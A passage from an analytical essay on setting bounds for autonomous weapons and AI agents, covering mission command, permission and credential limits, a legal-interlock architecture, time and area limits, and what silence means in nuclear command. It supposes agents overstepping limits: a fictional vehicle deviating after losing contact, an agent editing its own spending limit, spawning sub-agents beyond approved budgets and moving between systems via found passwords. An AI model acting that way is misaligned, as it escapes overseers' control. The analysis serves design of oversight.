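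The medical comparison may be most useful for its test of validity. A directive carries more weight if the patient had repeated, well-informed conversations with experts, and misleading or thin information can undermine it. By that standard, a manager's approval carries little weight if they click "allow" on a list of permissions without knowing how the agent behaves.

### Orders as constraints

Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to a field hospital to illustrate how a machine might receive orders under mission command. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one. In the spoken order, the commander tells the vehicle to put concealment above speed, to report if the risk of detection rises above a set level, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the journey time.

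Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey time. This is within its limit, so it only reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour anyway because the commander wanted the soldier alive, hidden and not much delayed. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves.

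Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative that mission command requires. The order is ambiguous, since "notify me with a recommendation" might or might not mean "and wait". A sergeant who knew the commander could probably tell. The vehicle acts despite the ambiguity, and relaxes a limit because it has lost contact. By contrast, under the US lost-communications clause of 2012, losing the link could never add to the targets a weapon was allowed to attack. Initiative is easy to justify when it means a short detour to save a life, but a vehicle with the same freedom might also relax the limit on detection to save time, and lead an enemy drone to the hospital.

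Hepworth and colleagues revise R. J. Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command machines can meet, relying largely on this story. They change "Yes and No" to "Yes" for understanding, intent, orders and initiative, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and keep "No" for mutual trust. The story is weak support for these changes because its writers chose the ending.

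They say a real vehicle would need its orders in a form that a machine can act on, covering the permitted actions, the constraints and the commander's intent. They suggest building on Onto4MAT, a formal vocabulary for teams of people and machines, but they do not produce the encoding. The 5% limit would be simple to encode, but the decision about the detour also depended on "Save the soldier's life, but not at any price", which would be much harder to encode.

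### Bounds for an AI agent

Businesses that use AI agents also write bounds for them, mostly with existing computer security tools. An allowlist names the suppliers, websites or commands that an agent may use, and a blocklist names those it may not. A scoped credential is a password or access token that opens only certain systems or permits only certain operations. A spending ceiling limits how much the agent can spend, and reserved actions require a person's approval. The military comparisons below are loose, but they show where the discretion lies.

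| Bound on an agent | Nearest military form | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Named targets | Which entry to use, when and for what purpose |
| Blocklist | No-strike list | Everything that the list's author did not think of |
| Scoped credential | A weapon without the range to reach other targets | Any use of the access it gives |
| Spending ceiling | A limit on ammunition | How to divide the money |
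| Reserved actions | "Weapons hold", with firing on a direct order | Recognizing that an action is reserved, unless separate software checks |

The choice between an allowlist and a blocklist resembles the one between "weapons tight" and "weapons free". The agent may touch something that isn't on the list only if the list is a blocklist.

The bounds also differ in how they are enforced. An instruction such as "pay only approved suppliers" works only if the agent interprets it correctly and follows it, which agents do not always do. A scoped credential is a form of external enforcement, a limit imposed by something outside the agent's own decisions. If the credential does not give access to the payroll system, the agent cannot use it to get in, however it interprets its instructions.

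### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues want to combine external enforcement with legal authority. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, would turn the clauses of a legal document into checks on each action.

1. An organization registers the agent and links it to an identified legal person who answers for it.
2. A responsible person drafts or approves the clauses that govern the agent. Each clause is ordinary legal text. Where the text can be reduced to a definite rule, such as a maximum payment, the drafters pair it with code.
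3. Before the agent acts, a separate program called the legal interlock confirms the agent's identity and tests the proposed action against the clauses.
4. The interlock returns one of four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action go ahead and "deny" stops it. "Escalate" sends it to a named person, either because the clauses cannot settle the matter or because they reserve it. "Forward" passes it to the server that holds the agent's legal documents, or to another server that the parties have agreed on.
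5. The interlock records the verdict, the time, the version of the clause and a digital fingerprint of the data involved.

In a cross-border payment, for example, the interlock would compare a bank agent's instruction with the agent's limit, the client's order and the contract between the two banks. For an amount above the limit, it would need a live verdict from the server before releasing the money. If a person approves an escalated action, the interlock carries out exactly the action the person saw, so an agent cannot get approval for one payment and then make another.

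Some clauses depend on context, such as a ban on misleading customers. For these, the parties can appoint a "semantic evaluator", which compares the proposed action with the wording of the standard. Blycha and colleagues also expect to train a machine-learning component on the responsible person's past decisions. That component could deny an action, narrow the agent's authority or require further approval, but it could never turn a "deny" into an "allow". This restriction is sensible because a mistake by the component cannot authorize anything that the clauses forbid, although the component can still miss a harmful action that they permit.

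Before launching a drone or robot that may lose its link, planners divide the clauses into two groups. "Edge clauses" go onto a dedicated chip inside the device. The chip checks every manoeuvre and blocks any that would break them, with or without a connection. "Cloud clauses" stay on the server, which checks the device's records against them once contact returns. In a fictional exercise, a search-and-rescue drone flies through mountains with four edge clauses and two cloud clauses. The mission plan also sets limits at which the drone's authority lapses.

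During the flight, only the edge clauses can prevent a breach, because breaches of the cloud clauses are discovered too late to stop. Escalating and forwarding also need a link, so an isolated chip can effectively only "allow" or "deny". The planners therefore have to decide in advance which of the two applies to each doubtful case.

The architecture is untested, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among their open questions. The nearest evidence they cite is a simpler prototype that Kereopa-Yorke and Praino built to govern AI models' answers to public servants. It also put fixed rules in a layer outside the model. Across about 12,600 scored responses, it improved all four models tested. But the prototype checked single written answers, and its designers exclude agents from their recommendations. The result makes an outside layer more plausible, but does not show that one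 can judge a long chain of actions.

There is also a commercial interest. Blycha and colleagues cite provisional patent applications that a company called LexChip filed in Australia and the United States for legal enforcement on the device itself.

### An invoice that passes every check

Even if the interlock worked perfectly, it could only apply the clauses that somebody had written. Suppose a small manufacturer lets an agent pay its suppliers overnight, and the finance manager sets these bounds:

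- pay only suppliers on the approved list, into the bank accounts on file;
- pay only invoices that match an open purchase order in item, quantity and price;
- pay no more than £10,000 on one invoice and £60,000 in one night;
- use a credential that can make payments from one account but cannot add suppliers or change their bank details;
- leave new suppliers, price differences and anything over the ceilings for a person.

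These are decent rules. They would stop an invented supplier, an inflated price and an agent that tried to empty the account.

On Tuesday night, the agent processes an invoice for £8,400 for twelve pumps. The supplier is on the list, the order is open, and the item, quantity and price match, so the agent pays. But the pumps had arrived cracked on Monday, and the warehouse manager had rejected them and emailed the purchasing department, which planned to withhold payment. The supplier is close to insolvency, so the manufacturer will probably never recover the money. The payment satisfied every bound because none of them covered the condition of the goods.

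The finance manager can add a rule that the warehouse must confirm goods arrived in good condition before the agent pays for them. The next night, the agent stops paying for electricity, software and legal advice, because the warehouse doesn't receive them. So the manager exempts services, and a month later the agent pays a roofer for a repair that still leaks. As with the Patriot's criteria, tightening the rule blocks payments the company wants to make, and loosening it allows payments the company doesn't want to make.

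The delivery rule also would not stop a thief who had tricked a clerk into changing a supplier's bank details the week before, because the agent would find the thief's account on file and pay into it. The rule is sound, but it relies on a false record, much as the Patriot's criteria relied on a transponder that had failed without anyone noticing.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge this problem of omitted conditions and cite others' work on it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell observes that if a system's objective leaves out something its designer cares about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme. The legal scholar Noam Kolt gives the example of an agent that runs an online business profitably by dubious means. Blycha and colleagues add that an agent could set misleading prices and still comply with both a spending ceiling and an allowlist of trading partners.

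Russell's point makes omissions from the rules more serious, because they can lead to harm even without bad luck. The cracked pumps were an accident that the rules didn't cover. But suppose the finance manager also tells the agent to earn as many early-payment discounts as it can. It might spend the whole £60,000 on discounted invoices every night and leave the electricity bill unpaid until the supplier cuts off the power. The unpaid bill would cause the harm, even though every payment the agent made was within its limits.

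Adding more checks helps less when they tend to fail together. Blycha and colleagues note that if safeguards fail independently, an unlawful act's chance of passing all of them is the product of its chances of passing each one. Three independent checks that each miss one bad payment in ten would together miss one in a thousand. Blycha and colleagues also warn that failures can be correlated, as they were with the pump invoice. The supplier list, the order match and the ceiling all passed it because none of them used the warehouse manager's email.

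### Leaving unclear cases to a person

Unclear cases can be reserved for a person only if something marks them as unclear. The pump invoice gave the agent no reason for doubt, and the Tornado had met all the criteria. When a rule omits a condition, the result is often a confident "allow", so an instruction to ask when unsure will miss some of the worst cases.

A semantic evaluator with access to the company's email might have found the warehouse manager's message and escalated the payment. That is an advantage over fixed rules, but the evaluator could also overlook or misread the message, which brings back some of the uncertainty that fixed rules were meant to remove.

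The alternative is to reserve whole categories by what is at stake, such as large payments, first payments and payments that nobody can recover. This does not depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it takes up people's time. If the manufacturer receives 300 invoices a night and reserves one in twenty, the finance manager has 15 to check in the morning, which takes about an hour at four minutes each. Lowering the ceiling to £5,000 would have caught the pumps. But if that ceiling reserved half of all invoices, the manager would have 150 to check, which would take ten hours, and the agent would have saved little labour.

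In practice, the manager would probably speed up instead. If there are too many escalations, the architecture narrows the agent's authority or requires a second approver, and it records each approval under a named person. Blycha and colleagues concede that their design does not cover how well that person evaluates each request. The record shows who approved the pumps, but not whether that person looked at anything beyond the amount.

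Their plan to learn from past decisions could make this worse. If a person consistently approves a certain kind of action, the machine-learning component may propose a new clause that allows it without asking, which the person only has to approve once. This saves effort if the earlier approvals were careful, but if the person was tired and approving by reflex, the clause lets the system keep taking actions that no one carefully reviewed.

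Caution can also do harm. Suppliers charge for late payment, and Blycha and colleagues note that wrongly narrowing an agent's authority can put its principal in breach of contract. If an air-defence crew waits for confirmation, a real missile may destroy its radar and kill the people nearby. How many cases to reserve for approval therefore depends on how much harm a wrong action or a delay would do, and whether anyone will be there to answer the request.

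Whether human approval prevents a mistake also depends on what the person knows. The Patriot crew had the power to hold fire, but they wrongly fired because they had much the same information as the machine. A finance manager who sees only the invoice and the order will approve the pumps too, but one who can also ring the warehouse might not.

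## How do limits on time, area and quantity work?

Suppose the finance manager does call the warehouse at six in the evening and hears that the pumps arrived in good order. The manager then allows the agent to pay the invoice overnight. At nine, a technician opens the crates and finds that the pumps are cracked. The approval was reasonable when the manager gave it but no longer is, even though nobody has changed a rule and the agent has done nothing unusual.

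Every permission is based on what someone believed about the world when they gave it, and the more time passes, the more likely it is that something has changed. Limits on time, area and quantity restrict how much a system can do before a person has to check the situation again, but they don't help the system notice changes.

### A target that keeps moving

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service in the early 1980s. A Navy training text, *Tomahawk*, gives its speed as about 550 miles per hour (478 knots) and its range against ships as 250 nautical miles. At that speed, a straight flight to full range takes about 31 minutes, and information about the target's position can become outdated in that time.

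A warship moving at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in half an hour. If the crew that fired the missile doesn't know which way the ship turned, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of that radius. The circle's area is about 707 square nautical miles, slightly smaller than Luxembourg.

More generally, the area is π(vt)², where v is the ship's top speed and t is the time since someone last saw it, including any delay before launch. Doubling the time quadruples the area. According to *Tomahawk Part 2*, a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the Navy's surveillance network usually took up to an hour to get a position to the firing ship. A position that was an hour old at launch would be 90 minutes old when the missile arrived, and the circle would cover about 6,400 square nautical miles, nine times the area for a position that was current at launch.

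A faster missile shrinks the circle in which the target could be. CIMSEC (2024), a forum for naval analysts, observes that warships' top speed has not changed in 80 years while missiles have become much faster, so a target's known position goes out of date less quickly relative to the missile's flight. Doubling the missile's speed halves the flight time and cuts the area of uncertainty that builds up during the flight to a quarter, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the hour that passed before launch.

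The Soviet navy dealt with the target ship's movement by having aircraft watch the ship and send corrections to the missile in flight. American submarine doctrine ruled that out, so the Tomahawk had to search. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a missile that found nothing at the end of its flight began a radar search of the area the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. The search used fuel, and according to Naval Gazing, only 250 of the roughly 450 nautical miles the missile could fly were usable as range. A missile that burned all its fuel would have been in the air for nearly an hour, and the ship would have kept moving during that time.

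Searching a larger area also meant meeting more ships. Planners tried to choose a flight path that would avoid merchant vessels, but they often had to estimate those vessels' positions from an old course and speed. The missile could also check for radar signals typical of its target, but this worked only if the target was transmitting.

In one simulation in the 1980s, according to Naval Gazing, 17 of 139 missiles hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships, 8 hit neutral ones and the remaining 61 apparently hit nothing. The Navy had wanted 90% to hit the intended target. This is a second-hand account of a single simulation, and the result would depend heavily on how crowded the simulated sea was. But GAO described a similar problem to Congress in 1981. Its report, *Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs*, said the Navy's ability to detect, classify and target ships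 beyond the horizon was "seriously limited". The Navy retired the missile in the early 1990s without using it in combat.

A commander may have found the 53 hits on other enemy ships acceptable, but the eight hits on neutral ships were unacceptable. The missile's built-in limits made such mistakes less likely but did not rule them out. They also capped the harm, since each missile had one warhead and could hit only one wrong ship.

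### Search boxes and loitering

The Tomahawk searched for a particular ship that someone had seen, while other weapons search an area for anything of a given type. The American LOCAAS, a small experimental munition meant to find mobile missile launchers, could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for objects that matched its library of targets. If it flew a shorter distance to the search area, it had fuel left to search a larger one.

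LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search area or mission time grew. A data link would have let an operator check the target, but it would also have added cost and given an enemy something to attack.

The Israeli Harpy has much looser limits. It flies over an area until it detects a radar that meets its criteria, then dives into it. Its manufacturer, IAI, advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) calculate from published ranges and speeds that a Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, compared with about four and a half minutes for HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. Palladyne AI, a company that markets the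 Harpy, claims missions of up to nine hours.

Scharre and Horowitz point out that the two weapons differ in how long they can fly and how much ground they can cover, but their sensors need not differ much in sophistication. A HARM fired without a specific target would run out of fuel before it found a radar, so a pilot has to know of a particular radar before firing. The fuel limit is a form of external enforcement that limits the damage and also means a person must choose the target. If the same missile carried several hours of fuel, crews could launch it at an area instead.

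A nine-hour search also relies on different assumptions from a four-minute flight. The search starts without a known radar position, so it depends on the belief that any radar in the area belongs to the enemy and has no civilians beside it. That belief can go out of date if, for example, an allied unit moves in during the sixth hour and switches on a radar that fits the criteria.

A long duration is not always dangerous, though. In 1979 the US Navy fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored to the deep-sea floor that released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. It could wait far longer than any aircraft can fly. Even so, Work rates the risk of a mistake as extremely low, because the mine stayed in one place, ignored surface ships and lay where there was nothing civilian to hit. Friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept away. That last safeguard could fail if a friendly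 captain had an old chart.

### The Red Cross's limits

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states write limits of this kind into law. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the duration, area and scale of operation, and the situations in which forces may use them, for example only where no civilians are present. It also calls for people to supervise these weapons and be able to deactivate them in time.

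These limits are meant to keep the user's judgment connected to a specific attack. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. A commander can do this for a known valley over the next twenty minutes, but for a whole province over the next two days, the commander would be guessing about circumstances that do not exist yet.

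Each limit covers a weakness in the others. A short mission can still do great harm in a crowded street, so the situation of use matters too. Restricting a weapon to a small area protects civilians less if it stays for a month, since refugees could arrive in that time. The limit on scale, meaning the number of attacks, caps how many mistaken strikes a wrong targeting criterion can cause.

In October 2026, 163 states in a UN committee backed a call to negotiate new rules, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet. But the weapons convention works by consensus, and Russia and the United States reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to make such rules binding. Some governments consider existing humanitarian law sufficient.

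The case for flexibility is that any single numerical limit is too strict for some weapons and too lenient for others. A legal maximum of two hours, for example, would have prohibited CAPTOR, a mine that posed little danger to civilians, but allowed a two-hour hunt for vehicles in a city. The Red Cross's proposal avoids this problem by giving no numbers, but then somebody has to set the limit each time, and states that want flexibility would like their own commanders to do it.

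Work objects mainly to the demand for live supervision. His example is a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own target vehicle within seconds. Supervising them would take 40 operators, and he warns that such a rule might push commanders back to less accurate unguided weapons. His argument is strong for munitions that fly for seconds but weaker for a weapon that searches for hours. Work also accepts that autonomous weapons should operate within authorized "spatial, and temporal bounds". He and the Red Cross therefore disagree largely about who sets the bounds and whether a person must also be able to intervene.

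### Expiry and revocation

ARI, an American advocacy group, warns that the risk of unintended attacks is highest when people have lost contact with a weapon and cannot recall it. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders. But a person needs a communications link to use those five seconds. Expiry is the only form of recall that works without a link, because the weapon already carries the order to stop when it leaves.

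If a commander grants a weapon authority for a time T and wants to withdraw it at time t, but has no link, the weapon can go on acting for T − t. If a ceasefire begins two hours into a nine-hour search, unwanted attacks may continue for seven more hours. If a HARM is in the air when the ceasefire begins, the remaining time is a few minutes at most.

If a grant of authority lasts for time T, the principal changes its mind at time t, and a message takes time d to get through, the unwanted period is d or T − t, whichever is shorter. A good link therefore makes a long grant less risky, and revocation makes almost no difference when the grant is much shorter than the delay. Without a link, the unwanted period averages half of T if the principal is equally likely to change its mind at any moment during the grant.

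This seems to favour very short grants, but a weapon is useless if its grant expires before it reaches its target, and it cannot get an extension while out of contact. T has to cover the journey, the search and some margin for headwinds. The onboard clock must also be protected against an enemy setting it back, which is a problem if it takes the time from satellite signals.

An AI agent on a working network can ask for more time, which a missile crew cannot do, so its principal can keep the time limit T short and renew it. Copying the long grants that armed forces accept out of necessity would give up one of the agent's main advantages. For the same reason, the grant should run from the time when the information behind it was current. If a manager gives approval at 5 p.m. for a task that starts at 2 a.m., the approval is already nine hours old when the agent starts.

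### Counting actions instead of hours

A time limit works tolerably well for a missile, because the missile's speed is known and it has one warhead. It works poorly for an AI agent, which in one hour might wait for a slow test to finish or change thousands of customer records.

An agent that performs 2,000 actions an hour performs 16,000 over an eight-hour night. If one in 10,000 actions falls outside its scope, it will take an average of 1.6 out-of-scope actions a night. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a night is 1 − 0.9999^16,000, or about 80%.

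| Grant | Actions | Expected errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours at 2,000 an hour | 16,000 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 1 hour at 2,000 an hour | 2,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 hour at 20,000 an hour | 20,000 | 2.0 | 86% |
| 500 actions at any speed | 500 | 0.05 | 5% |

If a grant is cut from a whole night to one hour, but a software update then makes the agent ten times faster, the risk is higher than it was under the overnight grant because the agent can do more in that hour than it previously could all night. A limit on the number of actions does not have this problem.

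Now suppose the manager grants one hour and the system renews it automatically, for a total of eight hours. The chance of a clean hour is about 82%, so the chance of eight in a row is 0.82^8, or about 20%, the same as for a single eight-hour grant. The renewals don't change the risk because nobody learns anything between one hour and the next.

Even hourly review helps less than one might expect. Suppose a reviewer checks every action at the end of each hour and stops the agent for the night after finding an error. The chance of at least one error during the night is still 80%, but the expected number falls from 1.6 to about 0.9, and no error goes unnoticed for more than an hour. Whether that is worth a person's time depends on whether an error is easier to repair after forty minutes than after seven hours.

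Review helps far more when errors are connected, as they often are. An agent that has misunderstood which customers to contact will probably make the same mistake with each of them. Suppose its errors come in runs of 100 but still average 1.6 a night. Most nights then have no errors, and about one night in 60 has a run of 100. A reviewer who checks the work after the first 20 errors can prevent the other 80. Connected errors also make a good record less reassuring, since with these numbers a month without any would be quite likely.

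Actions also differ in importance. A limit on the total number of actions counts reading a file the same as deleting one, and a single command can delete 500 files. At the 0.8% rate that Anthropic found, 16,000 actions would include about 128 irreversible ones, which most need a limit. It makes more sense to set separate limits on the money an agent spends, the messages it sends outside the company and the records it deletes than to set one large limit on all its actions.

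### Credentials, budgets and sub-agents

Time limits on agents' access mostly rely on technology that predates agents. An access token is a string of characters that a server issues to a program, which presents it with each request. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for tokens, the issuer can set how long each one lasts. The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, bases its authorization on OAuth 2.1, and its 2025 versions recommend short-lived tokens to limit the damage if someone steals one.

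An access token can cause the same problem as a lost communications link, even inside a data centre. Many servers check only the token's signature and expiry time and do not contact the issuer. If an administrator revokes a one-hour token after ten minutes, such a server will still accept it for another 50 minutes, which is again T − t. In Microsoft's Entra identity service, ordinary access tokens last between 60 and 90 minutes, but those for services that can receive prompt revocation notices may last up to 28 hours. The longer lifetime is reasonable only if somebody sends the notices and they arrive.

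Renewal is often automatic. SPIRE, a program that issues identities to software under a standard called SPIFFE, gives out certificates that last an hour by default and replaces them before they expire. The short lifetime limits how long a stolen certificate can be used, and an agent loses access within an hour after an administrator tells the issuer to stop. But the sleeping programmer's agent will keep getting a new certificate every hour until morning. Renewal would provide oversight only if the issuer withheld each new certificate until someone had looked at the last hour's work.

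Blycha and colleagues argue that OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE and Microsoft's version of Entra for agents can establish that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted the authority. A token can also remain valid after the reason for issuing it no longer applies.

Budgets on actions and spending are newer. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a 2025 toolkit for building agents, stops a run after ten calls to the model unless the developer chooses another number. One call can trigger several actions, so this limits the agent's actions only roughly and is mainly useful for stopping an agent stuck in a loop. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, is closer to the military model. It lets a shopper who will be absent sign an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry time, and gives the seller evidence of what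 the shopper authorized.

Whoever sets an agent's budget needs to prevent the agent from changing the limit or the count of what it has used. A missile cannot refill its own fuel tank, but an AI agent that can edit the file storing its spending limit effectively has no limit, even if it has never tried to change it.

Sub-agents, the helper agents that an agent starts for parts of a task, make actions harder to count. Suppose an agent has a budget of 2,000 actions and can start five sub-agents with 2,000 each. The total is then 12,000 actions. If one action in 10,000 is an error, the chance of at least one error rises from 18% to 70%. If each sub-agent can start five more with the same budget, there are 31 agents and 62,000 actions, and an error is nearly certain. The person who approved 2,000 actions may not know that the agent started any sub-agents.

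Every sub-agent's budget should come out of its parent's. An agent with 2,000 actions could then give 300 to each of five sub-agents and keep 500 for itself. A sub-agent's authority should also end no later than its parent's and cover nothing that its parent's does not. Revoking the parent's authority must revoke its sub-agents' authority too, because stopping the parent achieves little if they carry on. A simpler approach is to limit how many levels of sub-agents there can be. In 2025, for example, sub-agents in Claude Code could not start sub-agents of their own.

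### What "area" means on a network

A search box limits a weapon because the weapon uses fuel to cover distance. An agent on a network can reach a server in Singapore about as easily as one in the next room, so the nearest equivalent to an area is the set of systems, data and accounts that the agent can read or change.

An area defined by permissions can grow without the agent doing anything. A colleague may share a folder with the agent's account, or an administrator may add the account to a group with wider access. Unlike the size of a valley, an agent's permissions may change between planning and launch, so a principal who approved them in March needs to check them again in June.

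An agent can also use access to one system to gain access to others. A password in a configuration file, for example, may open a system that contains two more passwords. If every system holds working credentials for two others, an agent can reach 63 systems, including the first, in five steps. The number of newly reached systems doubles with each step, while the area of the circle around the moving warship grows only with the square of the time. Limiting where an agent starts therefore does little unless something also stops it from moving between systems.

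External barriers can enforce such limits on AI agents. According to Blycha and colleagues, NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched in September 2026, confines each agent to an isolated environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. This resembles a weapon that physically cannot fly out of its permitted area. A company can also apply an equivalent of the Red Cross's limit on situations of use by letting an agent work on a copy of the customer database, where a mistaken deletion harms nobody. A person then decides which changes to make to the real one.

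Barriers around an agent, however, may not contain its effects. An agent with access to a single email account can write to anyone in the world. An agent that may edit one shared piece of code can change the behaviour of every product that uses it, including on machines the agent has no permission to enter. A missile can also do harm outside its search box, such as by sinking a tanker whose oil drifts ashore, but most of its effects occur where it explodes. An agent's principal therefore has to work out which other systems each permitted system can change, and count those as part of the area too.

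## What should a system do when nobody answers?

An agent that stays within all its limits on time, area and quantity can still reach a step that its principal requires a person to approve. If it asks for approval and nobody answers, the person may be asleep, may have put off replying, or may never have received the request. The agent cannot tell which, so the principal has to decide beforehand what silence will mean. In the late 1950s, the United States gave silence two opposite meanings in its plans for nuclear war.

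### Silence as an order to turn back

American planners feared that Soviet missiles would destroy their bombers on the ground. To survive, the bombers had to take off as soon as a warning came, but the warning could be false. General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, set out a solution in the 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Crews would take off and head for their targets, but turn back at a set point unless they had received a "go" word. White called this "fail safe". President Eisenhower approved it that year under the name "positive control", according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

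A crew that heard nothing turned for home, and it did not need to know whether the reason was a false alarm, a broken radio or a jammed frequency. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that crews also had to put an order to proceed through several cross-checks before acting on it.

The accepted risk of positive control is that a needed action does not happen. In tests, the go word reached 95% of the aircraft, so in a war about one bomber in twenty might have flown home against the president's wishes. The wartime share would probably have been higher, because the transmitters were not under attack during the tests.

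White also claimed that there was not "the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false, which was too strong. A crew could have misread a message and attacked by mistake. Burr (2010), a historian at the National Security Archive, cites a former B-52 pilot who wrote that no electronic lock prevented crews from arming and dropping their bombs. Crews were under orders to turn for home, but nothing external enforced those orders. Flying armed bombers was also dangerous in itself. After the Air Force began routinely keeping some in the air, one crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968, and both accidents scattered radioactive debris.

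White recognized that positive control would not work for missiles, since nobody could turn them back. The method depends on a point where a system has moved towards its goal but can still return. An action that is complete as soon as it starts has no such point, so the system must get an answer before it begins.

### Silence as permission

If an attack killed the president or cut his communications, no go word would come, and the bombers would turn back just when the country needed them. Nuclear predelegation dealt with this case. In May 1957, Eisenhower authorized instructions that would let a few senior commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him. Burr (2001) explains that they could do so if the United States or its major forces came under attack and there was no time or no way to reach the president.

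The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of the bomber force, required more than loss of contact before a commander could retaliate for a nuclear attack on the United States. The attack had to have taken place, and procedures that the president had approved had to confirm it. The delegated authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or his successor. Commanders also had to ensure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

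The version for the Atlantic commander gave silence more weight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to identify every possible means of communication in advance, but once he had established that communications were impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. Silence was therefore a condition for acting alone and also evidence of the attack that justified it. Censors removed much of the surrounding text, so other safeguards may have applied.

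Predelegation accepts the risk that an unwanted action happens, which is the opposite of the risk that positive control accepts. Eisenhower tried to reduce this risk by choosing carefully who held the authority. He thought delegating to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and he expected only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. He also wanted a senior official to meet them and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

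The amount of force the instructions released also mattered. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the orders that stood until 1968. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers asked him to allow a limited response against one country, and to have commanders answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. *Notes of the President's Meeting* (National Security Archive, 1968) quotes Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, on the old orders: "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the change the next day.

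The advisers still allowed authority to be released when nobody answered, but they reduced what that authority covered. A company could likewise limit what an AI agent may do when nobody answers. If a server is under attack at night and the security team does not reply, the agent might be allowed to disconnect that server but not to shut down the whole network.

Positive control and predelegation could also operate together, at different levels. A bomber crew turned back if it heard nothing, but a commander who had not heard from his superiors might have the authority to send the crew onward. The Atlantic commander also had to warn crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Similarly, an agent might stop when its request goes unanswered, while a duty engineer who cannot reach the manager might be authorized to approve it in the manager's place.

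The two meanings of silence also give an enemy different incentives. If silence means stop, the enemy gains by jamming the radio. If silence can mean go, jamming may set off the attack the enemy wants to prevent, but this risk deters only an enemy who knows the rule. Predelegation stayed secret until the early 1980s, so before then it could have deterred Soviet leaders only if they guessed that it existed.

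### The submarine B-59

The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 faced a version of this problem in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines the Soviet navy had sent towards Cuba. The US Navy did not know that each carried one nuclear torpedo. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had spoken instructions to use it if an American attack holed their submarine.

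American ships hunted the submarines and dropped small explosive charges as a signal to surface, in effect asking them to identify themselves. The State Department had sent the Soviet Foreign Ministry a notice about this signal, but the captains later said they never received it. By their account, the crews heard the explosions without knowing they were a signal.

The accounts of what happened on B-59 on October 27 conflict. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, describes a crisis under water in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. He recalls that the air was foul, the temperature was above 45°C and men were fainting. By his account, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted the brigade's chief of staff, Vasili Arkhipov, and the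 political officer, and decided to surface.

Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his version, which the National Security Archive (2022) recounts, American aircraft and ships surprised Savitsky on the conning tower. Thinking the war had begun, he called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

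Arkhipov spoke about the incident in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that an aircraft's searchlights blinded the captain, who could not give any orders until he saw that the gunfire was passing alongside. He mentions an emergency dive only as something that could have happened, and he does not mention a nuclear order or any role of his own.

None of these witnesses is ideal. Ketov was on a different submarine, and Orlov was on board but not on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but he was defending the navy against a newspaper article he considered a smear. The captains' own draft report from December 1962 does not mention the incident. Sources even disagree about which account two other officers on board, Leonenko and Mikhailov, support. The National Security Archive cites them as evidence that the order was given on the surface, while Peace News,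 a campaign paper, says they agreed with Orlov that it was given under water. The popular story that Arkhipov alone prevented a nuclear war may be right, but the evidence for it is thin.

The accounts agree better about the crew's isolation. Arkhipov says that contact with headquarters was unreliable, that the submarine crews followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio, and that they learned how close war had been only after they got home. The instructions depended on whether an attack was under way, and the crew had to judge that with almost no information. In Orlov's version, Savitsky guessed at an explanation for both the silence and the explosions. In both Orlov's and Ketov's versions, he changed his plan after speaking to someone else, but an AI agent working alone has nobody to question its guess.

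### What a drone does when its signal fails

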